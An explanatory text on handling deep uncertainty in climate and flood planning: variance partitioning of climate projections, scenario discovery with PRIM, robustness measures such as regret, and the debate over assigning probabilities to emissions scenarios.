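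Modellers can still use analysis of variance to measure effects. White and colleagues approve of a study of marine larvae drifting in the Baltic Sea. The study ran 216 combinations of conditions three times each and compared how much of the variation in drifting distance each condition caused. White and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter in the real system. A standard error is also worth reporting, as a check on whether the analyst has made enough runs.

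### Emissions, models and natural variability

Climate researchers use a similar partition to measure how much of the spread in projected warming comes from the choice of scenario. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) took 15 climate models, each run under the same three emissions scenarios, and divided the variance of the 45 projections into three parts. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. Model uncertainty comes from models warming by different amounts under the same emissions. Natural variability is the fluctuation that would occur even if nothing were forcing the climate to change.

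They fitted a smooth curve to each run from 1950 to 2099 and counted the wobbles around it as natural variability. The variance between the models' curves within a scenario, averaged over the three scenarios, gave model uncertainty. The variance between the scenarios' average curves gave scenario uncertainty. They then added up the parts, assuming that these did not interact:

total variance = natural variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty.

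The measured effect of a scenario depends on the date. In the first decade, natural variability made up 40 to 60 per cent of the total uncertainty in regional temperature in most places. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere, and it made up more than 70 per cent of the total at high latitudes. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty was the largest part over much of the globe, although model uncertainty was still larger near the poles. The three scenarios give nearly identical global temperatures until about 2025, so a scenario effect measured over the first 25 years would have been close to zero, even if emissions have a large effect later.

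The result also depends on the baseline period. When Hawkins and Sutton divided the uncertainty by the expected warming since 2000, the ratio was lowest about 40 years ahead. When they measured warming from the average of 1971 to 2000, this low point became less pronounced, because the expected warming was larger to begin with.

The assumption of no interactions is not quite right. Yip and colleagues used two runs per model and scenario to separate interactions from natural variability. Interactions arise because some models respond more strongly than others to a change in emissions. These interactions accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance after the first two decades, which Hawkins and Sutton's method had counted as model uncertainty. A critic, Northrop, then repeated the analysis with all 97,200 ways of choosing two runs per model and scenario. In *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple,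 Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"*, Yip and colleagues accepted that the results depend on which runs are used.

The smooth curves are a bigger problem, because a slow natural swing over several decades can bend a curve and be counted as a difference between models. Lehner, Deser, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, measured this error using seven models, each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. They treated the runs of a single model as if they came from different models, so any model uncertainty the method produced was false. For global temperature, this false share peaked at about 10 per cent of total uncertainty around 2020 and fell below 5 per cent by 2040. For the temperature of the British Isles, the peak was between 10 and 50 per cent, depending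 on the model. The original method is therefore good enough for the globe but can be badly wrong for a region, where a council would want to use it.

Lehner and colleagues also repeated the partition for two later generations of climate models, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The table gives the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe. Natural variability makes up the remainder.

| Decade | Models | Scenario | Model | Natural |
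|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 2015–2024 | CMIP6 | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP6 | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP6 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

CMIP5 and CMIP6 give nearly opposite answers for mid-century. One reason is that the newer models disagree more about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Another is that the CMIP5 scenarios diverge after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios only after 2014, so the older ones have nine more years to diverge by mid-century. Neither reason concerns how much emissions affect the climate. Hawkins and Sutton had hoped that better science would reduce model uncertainty, but by this measure model uncertainty grew. Giving more weight to models that match recent warming brings the two generations' results closer together.

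The choice of scenario matters little for rainfall in most places throughout the century. Near Seattle, natural variability still accounts for more than 70 per cent of the uncertainty in winter rainfall in the 2090s. Pairing runs doesn't help much, because simulated weather is chaotic and two runs soon diverge. Comparing one run of each scenario would mostly measure natural variability, so modellers average over large sets of runs.

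### Adding shocks to a cross-impact pathway

When drivers are scored as "high" or "low", the outcome needs a different measure, such as the share of runs that end in a given state. Ross's April 2026 study of random shocks, which has not been peer reviewed, used a cross-impact matrix with 15 drivers of decarbonisation, scored by AI-simulated experts. A program moved the drivers step by step towards consistency in each of six periods from 2025 to 2050. Each run ended with high emissions, medium emissions or a path aligned with net zero. Ross compared four types of scenario, with 500 runs of each.

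| Type | Influence scores | Random shocks | Runs ending in high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | Fixed | To the scores, 4.5 times as strong in 2030 | About 0 |
| Different worlds | Three fixed versions | To the scores, with a different strength in each version | About 0 |
| Uncertain influences | Redrawn each period, with growing spread | To the scores and to their totals | 2.8% |
| Shocks only | Fixed | To the scores and to their totals | About 0 |

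With uncertain influences, 2.8 per cent of runs ended in high emissions and the other 97.2 per cent in medium emissions or net zero. Ross calls an outcome unexpected if it occurs in some runs but fewer than 15 per cent, and only high emissions met this definition.

The shocks alone had very little effect on where the runs ended up. The share of net-zero runs jumps in 2030, when the one-off shock occurs, but it also jumps in the other three types, so the shock is not the cause. The original scores lead most starting points towards net zero, and all the runs begin with every driver in its middle state. In the one-off type, an average of 43 per cent of the periods ended with at least one driver still under pressure to change. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the shock either, because Ross stopped the program after seven steps per period, which left many runs unsettled.

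Ross warns against concluding that doubt about the influences adds 2.8 percentage points to the chance of high emissions, because the types differ in several ways at once. Even the last two types in the table, which look most alike, use random shocks of different size and persistence. To isolate the effect of this doubt, one would have to run fixed and uncertain scores with identical shock settings, preferably with the same random draws.

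### Why a spread of scenarios is not a confidence interval

Ross puts a 99 per cent confidence interval around each share. For 14 runs out of 500, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.4 per cent. It describes how far the share might move if Ross made many more runs with the same settings. The interval is valid for the model's behaviour, but not for the chance that the world ends up with high emissions.

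The shaded band between the highest and lowest scenarios on many charts isn't a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated random samples, and nobody draws scenarios at random. Suppose the port council has three scenarios for sea-level rise, of 1, 2 and 3 metres. Treated as a random sample, they give a 95 per cent interval of 2 metres plus or minus 2.5. If a consultant adds four more scenarios of 2 metres each, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.5, although nobody has learned anything new about sea-level rise.

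Critics had complained that Hawkins and Sutton's charts made the average of the scenarios look like a best estimate. Lehner and colleagues agree that it is not one. The scenarios have no probabilities, so their average is no more likely than any one of them, and they are not evenly spaced either. Yip and colleagues also do not regard their models and scenarios as a sample from a wider population. Hawkins and Sutton add that their figures measure how far projections differ from one another, which may have little to do with how far the projections will be from the truth. They think each of their estimates is probably a lower limit.

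A band also mixes different causes. Ross points out that its width could reflect a passing shock, a different storyline or ignorance about how the system works, and readers can't tell which from the chart.

The share that Hawkins and Sutton's method assigns to scenarios also depends on who chose the scenarios and why. The emissions set that climate researchers published in April 2026 covers a narrower range than its predecessor, so the same calculation would probably make emissions look less important, even with identical climate models. That change would partly reflect knowledge about which emissions are still plausible and partly the committee's choice of where to set the range's limits, but the calculation cannot separate the two.

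## How do analysts find the conditions under which a plan fails?

The port council may care less about which driver causes most of the variation in its future losses than about whether, and under what conditions, the barrier it has designed will fail. To find out, analysts can run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, mark the runs that end badly, and look for conditions those runs share. Those conditions become the scenario worth discussing. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backward. In the usual order, people have to agree on a prediction before they can compare plans, and they may never agree on one.

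The reversal also changes when analysts narrow down the drivers. A group working with two axes sets most drivers aside before it explores anything. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) argue in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that this loses interesting combinations. In the reversed order, analysts vary every driver in the runs, then drop the ones that do not separate good runs from bad.

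### The steps of robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers proposed in 2003, repeats four steps. The people involved in the decision first agree on their goals, the uncertainties and the plans to compare. Analysts then use a model to test each plan in many futures. In the third step, scenario discovery, they search the results for conditions in which a plan misses its goals. Finally, everyone compares the trade-offs between the plans. If scenario discovery suggests a way to fix a plan, the revised plan goes through the steps again, and the process continues until the participants settle on a plan.

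The loop can only select from plans that somebody has put into it, so a later version uses a search program to generate them. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) point out in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* that this program originally searched for the best plans in a single reference scenario and only then tested them in other futures. It could miss a plan that was slightly worse in the reference scenario but much better in others. Eker and Kwakkel instead searched under several scenarios, chosen to be troublesome and different from one another, and found more robust plans for an imaginary city that has to decide how much pollution to release into a lake.

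Some experimental evidence suggests that working with scenarios helps people choose. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants managed an invented fishery with a computer tool that showed them either scenarios or forecasts. Only 5 per cent of their options held up in the worst cases, and participants who saw scenarios chose robust options more often. A single experiment with an invented fishery is limited evidence, and *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) lists more extensive evaluation of the method among the work still to do.

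### Trimming a box of conditions

For the third step most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen explain as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains all the runs.
2. For each driver, consider cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of its range. If the driver has categories, consider dropping one of them.
3. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
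4. Repeat, and keep a record of every box along the way.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a little, often a tenth of the remaining runs or less, so one poor cut does limited harm. The analyst then picks a box from the record. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert judged boxes by two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

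density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box.

They also wanted a box that people could understand, and analysts usually judge this by how few drivers the box restricts.

If the port council counts a yearly loss of 2 or more as a failure, three of the eight cases in the flood-loss table are failures. Removing the low-exposure cases leaves four cases, three of them failures. Removing either the cases with today's climate or those with strong protection would leave four cases with only two failures, so PRIM removes the low-exposure cases first.

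| Box | Cases inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | 3 | 100% | 38% |
| High exposure | 4 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| High exposure and weak protection | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |

The larger box covers every failure but gives the council one false alarm. The smaller box has no false alarms but leaves out the large, well-protected city in a warmer climate, which also loses 2.4 a year. A box defined by "high exposure and a warmer climate" would score exactly the same as the smaller box, so the choice between these two is arbitrary. An analyst needs both to describe all the failures without false alarms. PRIM can find the second by setting aside the runs in the first and starting again.

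The conditions for failure are harder to summarize in real cases. Bryant and Lempert studied a proposal for the United States to get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and looked for conditions that would make it too expensive. They varied nine drivers, including the cost of producing biofuel and the amount of fuel that a ton of biomass yields. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* imitates their analysis with 882 runs, 89 of which count as failures. Every run in its first box is a failure, but the box covers only 51 per cent of the failures and restricts six drivers, which is more than most policymakers could keep in mind.

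Some of those conditions may also be due to chance in the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) notes that PRIM tends to overfit and recommends testing each condition. The analyst removes one condition from the box and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result as good as the original. Without "weak protection", 75 per cent of the cases in the flood box are failures. Two cases drawn at random from that box would both be failures 56 per cent of the time, so two failures out of two would be little evidence that protection matters. Twenty failures out of twenty would be good evidence, because chance would produce that result only 0.3 per cent of the time.

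### A water agency prepares for a drier climate

The Inland Empire is part of Southern California where towns are replacing farmland. In 2005 its water wholesaler, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, planned that by 2025 it would use 75 per cent more groundwater and recycle about 86 million cubic metres of wastewater a year, more than six times as much as before. The plan did not account for climate change.

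*Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how David Groves and colleagues at RAND then tested the agency's water-management plan. Climate scientists combined 21 models, which projected that by 2030 summers would be up to 2°C warmer and that winter precipitation would probably fall, by up to 20 per cent, but could rise by 10 per cent. They turned these ranges into hundreds of monthly weather sequences. Groves's team also varied how soon the agency would meet its recycling and groundwater targets, how much rain would soak into the ground, how much water new housing would use, how climate change would affect imported water, and what imports and water-saving programmes would cost.

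The team used a model of the region's water flows to simulate the plan in 200 futures to 2040. For each future, they calculated the total cost over 35 years, including shortages, which they priced at about 2.5 times the current price of imports. They counted the plan as failing if this total exceeded $3.75 billion, 20 per cent more than the agency expected to pay if all its assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

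Using scenario discovery, analysts then found that high costs depended on three conditions occurring together. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10 per cent, the share of it reaching the aquifers had to fall by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to reduce imports more than expected. If any one of these conditions was missing, the plan usually did reasonably well.

The team compared the plan with eight alternatives. Four added new measures immediately and then never changed. The other four could also add measures later if the region's water reserves ran low.

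| Plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never changed | nearly 120 |
| 2005 plan, with later additions if reserves run low | about 30 |
| The same, with more recycling and dry-year storage now | 25 |
| 2005 plan, with all the new measures now | almost none |

According to Lempert and colleagues, the agency chose the third of these. Doing everything at once would have been safer and perhaps cheaper, since the agency expected local water to cost less than imports, but it would have taken a lot of staff time and political capital, which the model did not include. They also report that the analysis won over some ratepayers who doubted climate change, though they developed the method and so are assessing their own work.

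### Signposts, triggers and adaptive pathways

Most of the improvement came from the rule for adding measures later. Such a rule needs a signpost, which is a quantity people monitor, and a trigger, which is the value at which they act. In the Inland Empire, the signpost was the average difference between available supply and demand over five years. If that difference fell below a set minimum, the agency would capture more storm water and promote more efficient use.

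Adaptive pathways extend this idea to a sequence of decisions. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) describes a pathway as a set of initial actions, long-term options, and signals for moving from one to another. Planners estimate each action's tipping point, when it will stop being good enough, and work out what could follow. Scenario discovery can help locate tipping points, because the edge of a failure box marks where an action stops working. The port city might start with a three-metre barrier that can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and later raise it, add pumps or move people off the lowest ground. The city would lose the option of raising the barrier if it saved money on the foundations now.

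The trigger has to come early enough for the council to finish the work before the sea reaches the limit. If raising the barrier takes ten years and the sea could rise by 1 centimetre a year, the council must start when the sea has risen by 40 centimetres, which is 10 centimetres below the limit. But if the sea then rises by 2 centimetres a year, it will pass the limit after five years, with the work half done. A trigger therefore depends on an assumption about how fast conditions can worsen, and people may disagree about that assumption. Adaptive plans work best against dangers that build up slowly and visibly, and they rely on a future council being willing to pay.

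Governments have been slow to adopt these methods, partly because guidance is scattered, according to Schlumberger and colleagues. They collected 28 guides and games and 16 software tools to make them easier to find.

### Three measures of robustness

Counting the futures in which a plan fails is only one way to measure its robustness. Suppose the port council compares three plans by their total yearly cost, which is flood losses plus spending on protection. With no new protection, the unprotected share stays at 0.8. Sea walls would reduce it to 0.4 and cost 1.2 a year, and a large barrier would reduce it to 0.1 and cost 2.5 a year. Across the four futures, the city has either as much property as today or three times as much, and the climate is either the same as today's or warmer.

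| Plan | Today's city, today's climate | Today's city, warmer | Large city, today's climate | Large city, warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Sea walls | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Barrier | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The worst-case measure looks only at each plan's highest cost and favours the barrier, at 3.1. Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the lowest cost that any plan could have achieved in the same future:

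regret(plan, future) = cost(plan, future) − lowest cost in that future.

The usual rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. A satisficing measure counts the futures in which a plan is good enough, which here means its cost is below 2.

| Plan | Highest cost | Largest regret | Futures with cost below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Sea walls | 3.6 | **0.8** | 1 |
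| Barrier | **3.1** | 1.8 | 0 |

On these numbers, "no new protection" is the most robust plan by the satisficing measure, with two acceptable futures, because that measure doesn't account for how badly a plan fails. Each of the other measures favors a different plan. The barrier has a good worst case, but it would cost the council an extra 1.8 a year if the city never grows and the climate stays the same. Sea walls are never the single cheapest plan, but they never cost more than 0.8 above the cheapest. If the council would accept any cost below 3.5, the barrier would be acceptable in all four futures and the other two plans in three each.

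*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for predicting when robustness measures will agree, and tests it on cases in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) recommends using several measures. That is sensible, but when the measures disagree, the council still has to decide which kind of failure it most wants to avoid.

### Regret and the speed of emissions cuts

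In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues apply regret to a much larger decision, how fast to cut CO2 emissions. They built 100 integrated assessment models by combining the five SSPs with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were true, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. A path's regret in a given model is the welfare lost by following it instead of that model's own best path.

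The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths take longer, and 30 per cent reach zero only after 2100. With the 2050 path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and reaches 2.6°C in the hottest model, while some combinations of the other paths and models reach 5°C.

Cutting emissions too slowly causes much more regret than cutting them too fast. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount produces four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from a damage estimate in which warming slows economic growth, so the losses accumulate over time.

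Part of this imbalance may come from the choice of models. The five damage estimates differ widely, but both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same older model and differ only in when large-scale carbon dioxide removal becomes possible. The study varies other cost assumptions too, but it averages over them within each model, so it never treats a future with extremely expensive cuts as a separate case. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of usable cost models limited their choice.

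They also compare their result with a path that maximises average welfare when all 100 models count equally. That path reaches zero almost thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to the move from expected welfare to regret. They add that the candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. But average regret and average welfare always rank paths in the same order. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best path in each model minus the path's own average welfare, and the first of these numbers is the same for every path. (In the port example, each plan's average regret is its average cost minus 1.975.) The two dates probably differ because the low-regret path was chosen from the study's 100 candidates, whereas the equal-weight path could be constructed from scratch. The case for 2050 therefore rests on maximum regret, which depends on the most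 extreme models in the set.

The main result held with a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to future generations' consumption. The study did not test a satisficing measure. Its paths never change in response to new information, so it cannot show how much an adaptive policy would reduce the regret.

### Does the analyst's choice of ranges decide the answer?

The Inland Empire's plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, but RAND ran this comparison only for futures in which precipitation declines, so the 60 per cent failure rate is not the probability that the plan would fail. The plan did well in wetter futures, which the climate models also allowed, so including some would have lowered the share of failures. In most samples, few futures would meet all three conditions at once, and the conditions can account for so many failures here only because dry futures dominated this sample.

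*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* objects to the whole approach because analysts who decline to assign probabilities still make assumptions about how far each driver can vary and whether the drivers vary independently. If drought in the Inland Empire tends to coincide with drought in the places that supply its imported water, for instance, an analyst who samples the two separately will underestimate how often they occur together.

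The failure threshold matters just as much. If the port council lowers its limit from 2 to 1.5, the flood-loss table has four failures, one for each case in which at least two drivers are high, and exposure is no longer a better first cut for PRIM than the other drivers. At 2.5, only one case fails, and the box needs all three conditions. Keeping the limit at 2 but narrowing the exposure range to between 1.5 and 2.5 has the same effect as lowering the limit to 1.5. Analysts could therefore tell the council that growth is the main danger or that no driver stands out, depending on the chosen limit and exposure range, even though neither choice changes the floods themselves.

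One remedy is to repeat the search with different thresholds. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues did this for the Upper Colorado River, using several definitions of failure for each water user, and found that different users were vulnerable to different conditions. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and compares alternative measures of harm before selecting drought storylines.

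Analysts can also report where a plan starts to fail instead of how often it fails. The location of that boundary depends much less than the failure rate does on how many runs fall on each side. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 parameters in thousands of runs, and two of them best separated the futures in which the guarantee saved taxpayers money from those in which it cost them money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both concluded that the guarantee would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would compensate nobody. The guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. A sceptic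 could still question RAND's model, but could see which assumption the two agencies' conclusion depended on without accepting RAND's sampling.

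## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

A member of Congress could have learned from RAND's insurance study which two conditions the decision depended on, but would still have had to guess the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether scenario writers should supply such probabilities.

### The dispute of 2001

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gives no probability for any of its scenarios and warns readers not to treat any of them as a central estimate. The IPCC team agreed that the future is inherently unpredictable and that people would differ over which storylines were more likely. Leaving out probabilities was a choice, since economists already had ways to estimate them. In 1983, Nordhaus and Yohe's *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions* had given both a best guess and an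 estimate of its uncertainty.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, had urged the IPCC team to provide subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly an informed person believes something. He did not persuade them, and in May 2001 he made his case in the journal *Nature*. He wrote that policy analysts need probabilities to judge how serious the effects of climate change might be, and that they will have to work them out themselves if the experts supply none. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) reports that this happened the same year, when climate modellers who wanted a probabilistic temperature projection treated the scenarios as equally likely.

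Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the probabilities it produces depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC divided one of its four storylines, A1, into three groups with different energy technologies. Weighting the four storylines equally gives A1 a probability of 25 per cent, while weighting the six resulting groups equally gives it 50 per cent.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in July. They argued that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones. Emissions in 2100 depend on what societies choose, and the twenty-first century happens only once, so nobody can count how often each choice occurs. In their view, experts who don't know the answer would only hide their ignorance by giving a probability. Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to give probabilities for things they cannot measure, such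 as how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because they have no other Earths to test.

On frequencies, Schneider seems to be right. A better reason for treating societies differently is that people react to forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this a largely intractable problem for prediction. If the IPCC announced an 80 per cent chance of very high emissions, governments might cut emissions and make the forecast wrong, whereas a forecast of how fast an ice sheet will melt doesn't change the rate at which it melts. But this matters much more to a large government choosing its own emissions than to the port city, which has almost no influence on the world's emissions and has to live with whatever others decide.

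The two sides still disagreed in 2007, when the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* described both positions without choosing between them. The report added that every method of assigning a probability distribution to emissions requires subjective judgement.

### How detail makes a storyline seem likely

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to storylines for a different reason. He and the physicist David Keith argued in 2008 that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Morgan restates this argument in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*.

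Logically, detail has the opposite effect. Suppose a storyline for the port begins with a collapse in trade, which has a 30 per cent chance. If that happens, there is an 80 per cent chance that young people leave, then a 60 per cent chance that the shrunken city neglects its sea walls, and then a 50 per cent chance that a storm ruins the old town. The probability of the whole story is

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072,

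or about 7 per cent. Each step makes the next one easier to believe, so the story becomes more convincing as its probability falls.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake, now called the conjunction fallacy, in 1983. They asked one group of students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year. Another group estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than a thousand. The second event can't be more likely, because it is a special case of the first. Yet the average estimate was 2.2 per cent for any such flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by a California earthquake.

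Morgan argues that storylines seem too probable and also make people underestimate the range of possible futures. A reader can make both errors at once. Suppose the true chance of a ruinous flood in the port is 25 per cent, of which the trade story accounts for 7 and all other routes for 18. A councillor who has just read the story might give it 15 per cent and all other routes only 3. She has more than doubled the probability of the story, but her total of 18 per cent still underestimates the chance of a ruinous flood.

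Some people regard this effect as an advantage. Morgan quotes a handbook chapter on forecasting in which W. Larry Gregory recommends scenarios because they raise people's expectation that an event will occur, which helps win acceptance for a forecast. Supporters of storylines argue, more convincingly, that a story makes people think creatively about futures they would otherwise ignore. The councillor did learn one way that ruin could come about, but she would have learned more from Morgan's proposed method, bounding analysis, in which analysts list every development that could make a quantity very high or very low and have critics repeatedly revise the lists.

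Morgan concedes to the IPCC that asking for the probability of a single scenario, such as A2, is not useful. A scenario is one line through a continuous space of possible futures, and any exact line has a probability of zero. A better question is how likely emissions are to end up between two given levels.

### The scenario that became business as usual

The dispute had practical consequences for RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs, and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Researchers designed RCP8.5 to show climate modellers what very high emissions would do. It described a world with a large population, slow income growth, slow technical progress and heavy coal use.

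RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways without a climate target, so anyone who wanted to show the consequences of doing nothing was likely to choose it. Its strong warming stood out from natural variability, which made it convenient for impact studies. Its modellers described it in 2011 as a conservative business-as-usual scenario, but many later studies dropped the word "conservative" and presented it as the future to expect without new climate policies. A US government report, *Global-Change Scenarios*, had warned in 2007 against choosing one scenario and treating it as a confident prediction. But RCP8.5 came without a probability, and as Srikrishnan and colleagues point out, readers could take it for the most likely future, an extreme one, or something in between.

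In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. They wrote that reaching it would take about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while existing policies put the world on course for roughly 3°C of warming. They also thought that exaggerating the danger could make people give up on reducing it.

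Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of its path, and that it also best matched projected emissions to 2050 under current and stated policies. This is a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to plan for mid-century, although Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how Schwalm's team counted emissions from land use. The match is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways' cumulative emissions had hardly diverged by 2020 and most of RCP8.5's extra coal use comes later.

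ScenarioMIP for CMIP7, the April 2026 scenario set, dropped emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. It calls them implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Its new high scenario is meant to have emissions about as high as is still plausible.

Calling a scenario "implausible" is a judgement about its probability, but without a number, planners can't tell whether they should still consider it. Parts of the Dutch coast have defences designed for a storm expected once in 10,000 years, which has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any given century. If the scenario designers meant that SSP5-8.5 has a 1 per cent chance, a flood engineer working to that standard should still consider it, but she can ignore it if they meant one in a million.

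### Projections that come with probabilities

*Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, by Srikrishnan and colleagues, estimates probabilities for future emissions. It fits a small emissions model to more than a century of data and adjusts it with expert assessments, including the survey in Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019). It then projects emissions with existing climate policies and no technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The 90 per cent range for cumulative emissions from 2018 to 2100 is about 700 to 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon, with a median near 1,200 billion. Emissions in SSP5-8.5 are about 2,100 billion tonnes, and the model gives less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding that.

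They did not assign a probability to every assumption. Estimates of how much fossil fuel remains differ, so they ran the model separately with 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon in the ground. They also ran it with carbon-free energy arriving late. The range of cumulative emissions barely changed across these runs.

The 1 per cent figure is less reliable than this stability suggests. In SSP5-8.5, coal regains a larger share of the world's energy. The model rules this out by construction, however much fuel it assumes is in the ground. Srikrishnan and colleagues also note that the carbon cycle could amplify warming, so the world might reach a forcing of 8.5 with lower emissions. They treat SSP5-8.5 as a tail risk and recommend SSP3-7.0 or SSP4-6.0 as a baseline.

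van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise between Schneider and the IPCC. It is hard to give a probability distribution for economic growth in 2080 without knowing whether the world will integrate or split into blocs, but easier within a storyline that settles the question. They therefore set separate ranges for each of the IPCC's storylines and sampled from them in 750 runs of an energy model. Without climate policy, emissions over the century came to between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. The storylines themselves still have no probabilities, so a user who wants a single distribution has to supply those.

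Emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 are well inside this range but almost impossible in the other model. The earlier starting date, 2000 instead of 2018, explains only about 150 billion tonnes of the difference. Most of the difference must come from the models and the judgements behind them, and neither range includes this uncertainty.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, went furthest towards the probabilities Schneider wanted. Kevin Rennert and colleagues combined statistical models with expert surveys to produce thousands of joint paths for population, income and emissions to the year 2300. They asked the experts to allow for future changes in climate policy, the kind of social choice that Grübler and Nakicenovic thought had no probability. Combined with models of the climate and the damage from warming, the paths gave an average cost of $185 for each extra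 tonne of carbon dioxide, with a 90 per cent range of $44 to $413. A regulator can put $185 into a cost-benefit analysis, which she couldn't do with five SSPs. But her analysis then depends on what a small group of specialists believed about politics over the next three centuries.

### When experts differ by a factor of a hundred

A harder test is a catastrophe that few people have studied and no one has seen. Suppose a disaster would cost the port $100 billion. One group of experts puts the chance of it happening this century at 0.1 per cent, and another puts it at 10 per cent. The city could eliminate the risk for $2 billion. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in billions of dollars.

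| Choice | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 |
| Prevent it | 2 | 2 |

People who favour expected value think the council should settle on its own best probability and choose the option with the lower expected cost. If it trusts both groups equally and takes the ordinary average of their estimates, the probability is 5.05 per cent, the expected cost of doing nothing is $5.05 billion, and prevention is well worth paying for. But some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the estimates' product, which is also a respectable way to average two numbers. It gives a probability of 1 per cent, which lowers the expected cost of doing nothing to $1 billion, so the council should accept the risk instead.

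The ordinary average also depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the first group lowered its figure from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the average would fall only from 5.05 to 5.00 per cent. Anyone who wants the council to spend money therefore has a reason to find an expert who gives a high estimate. A defender of expected value can reply that the council still has to decide, and that doing nothing amounts to betting that the chance is below 2 per cent. Smith and Stern (2011), however, think expected-utility analysis isn't viable when climate science can't supply the probabilities a decision needs, but that governments can still act rationally by managing the risk.

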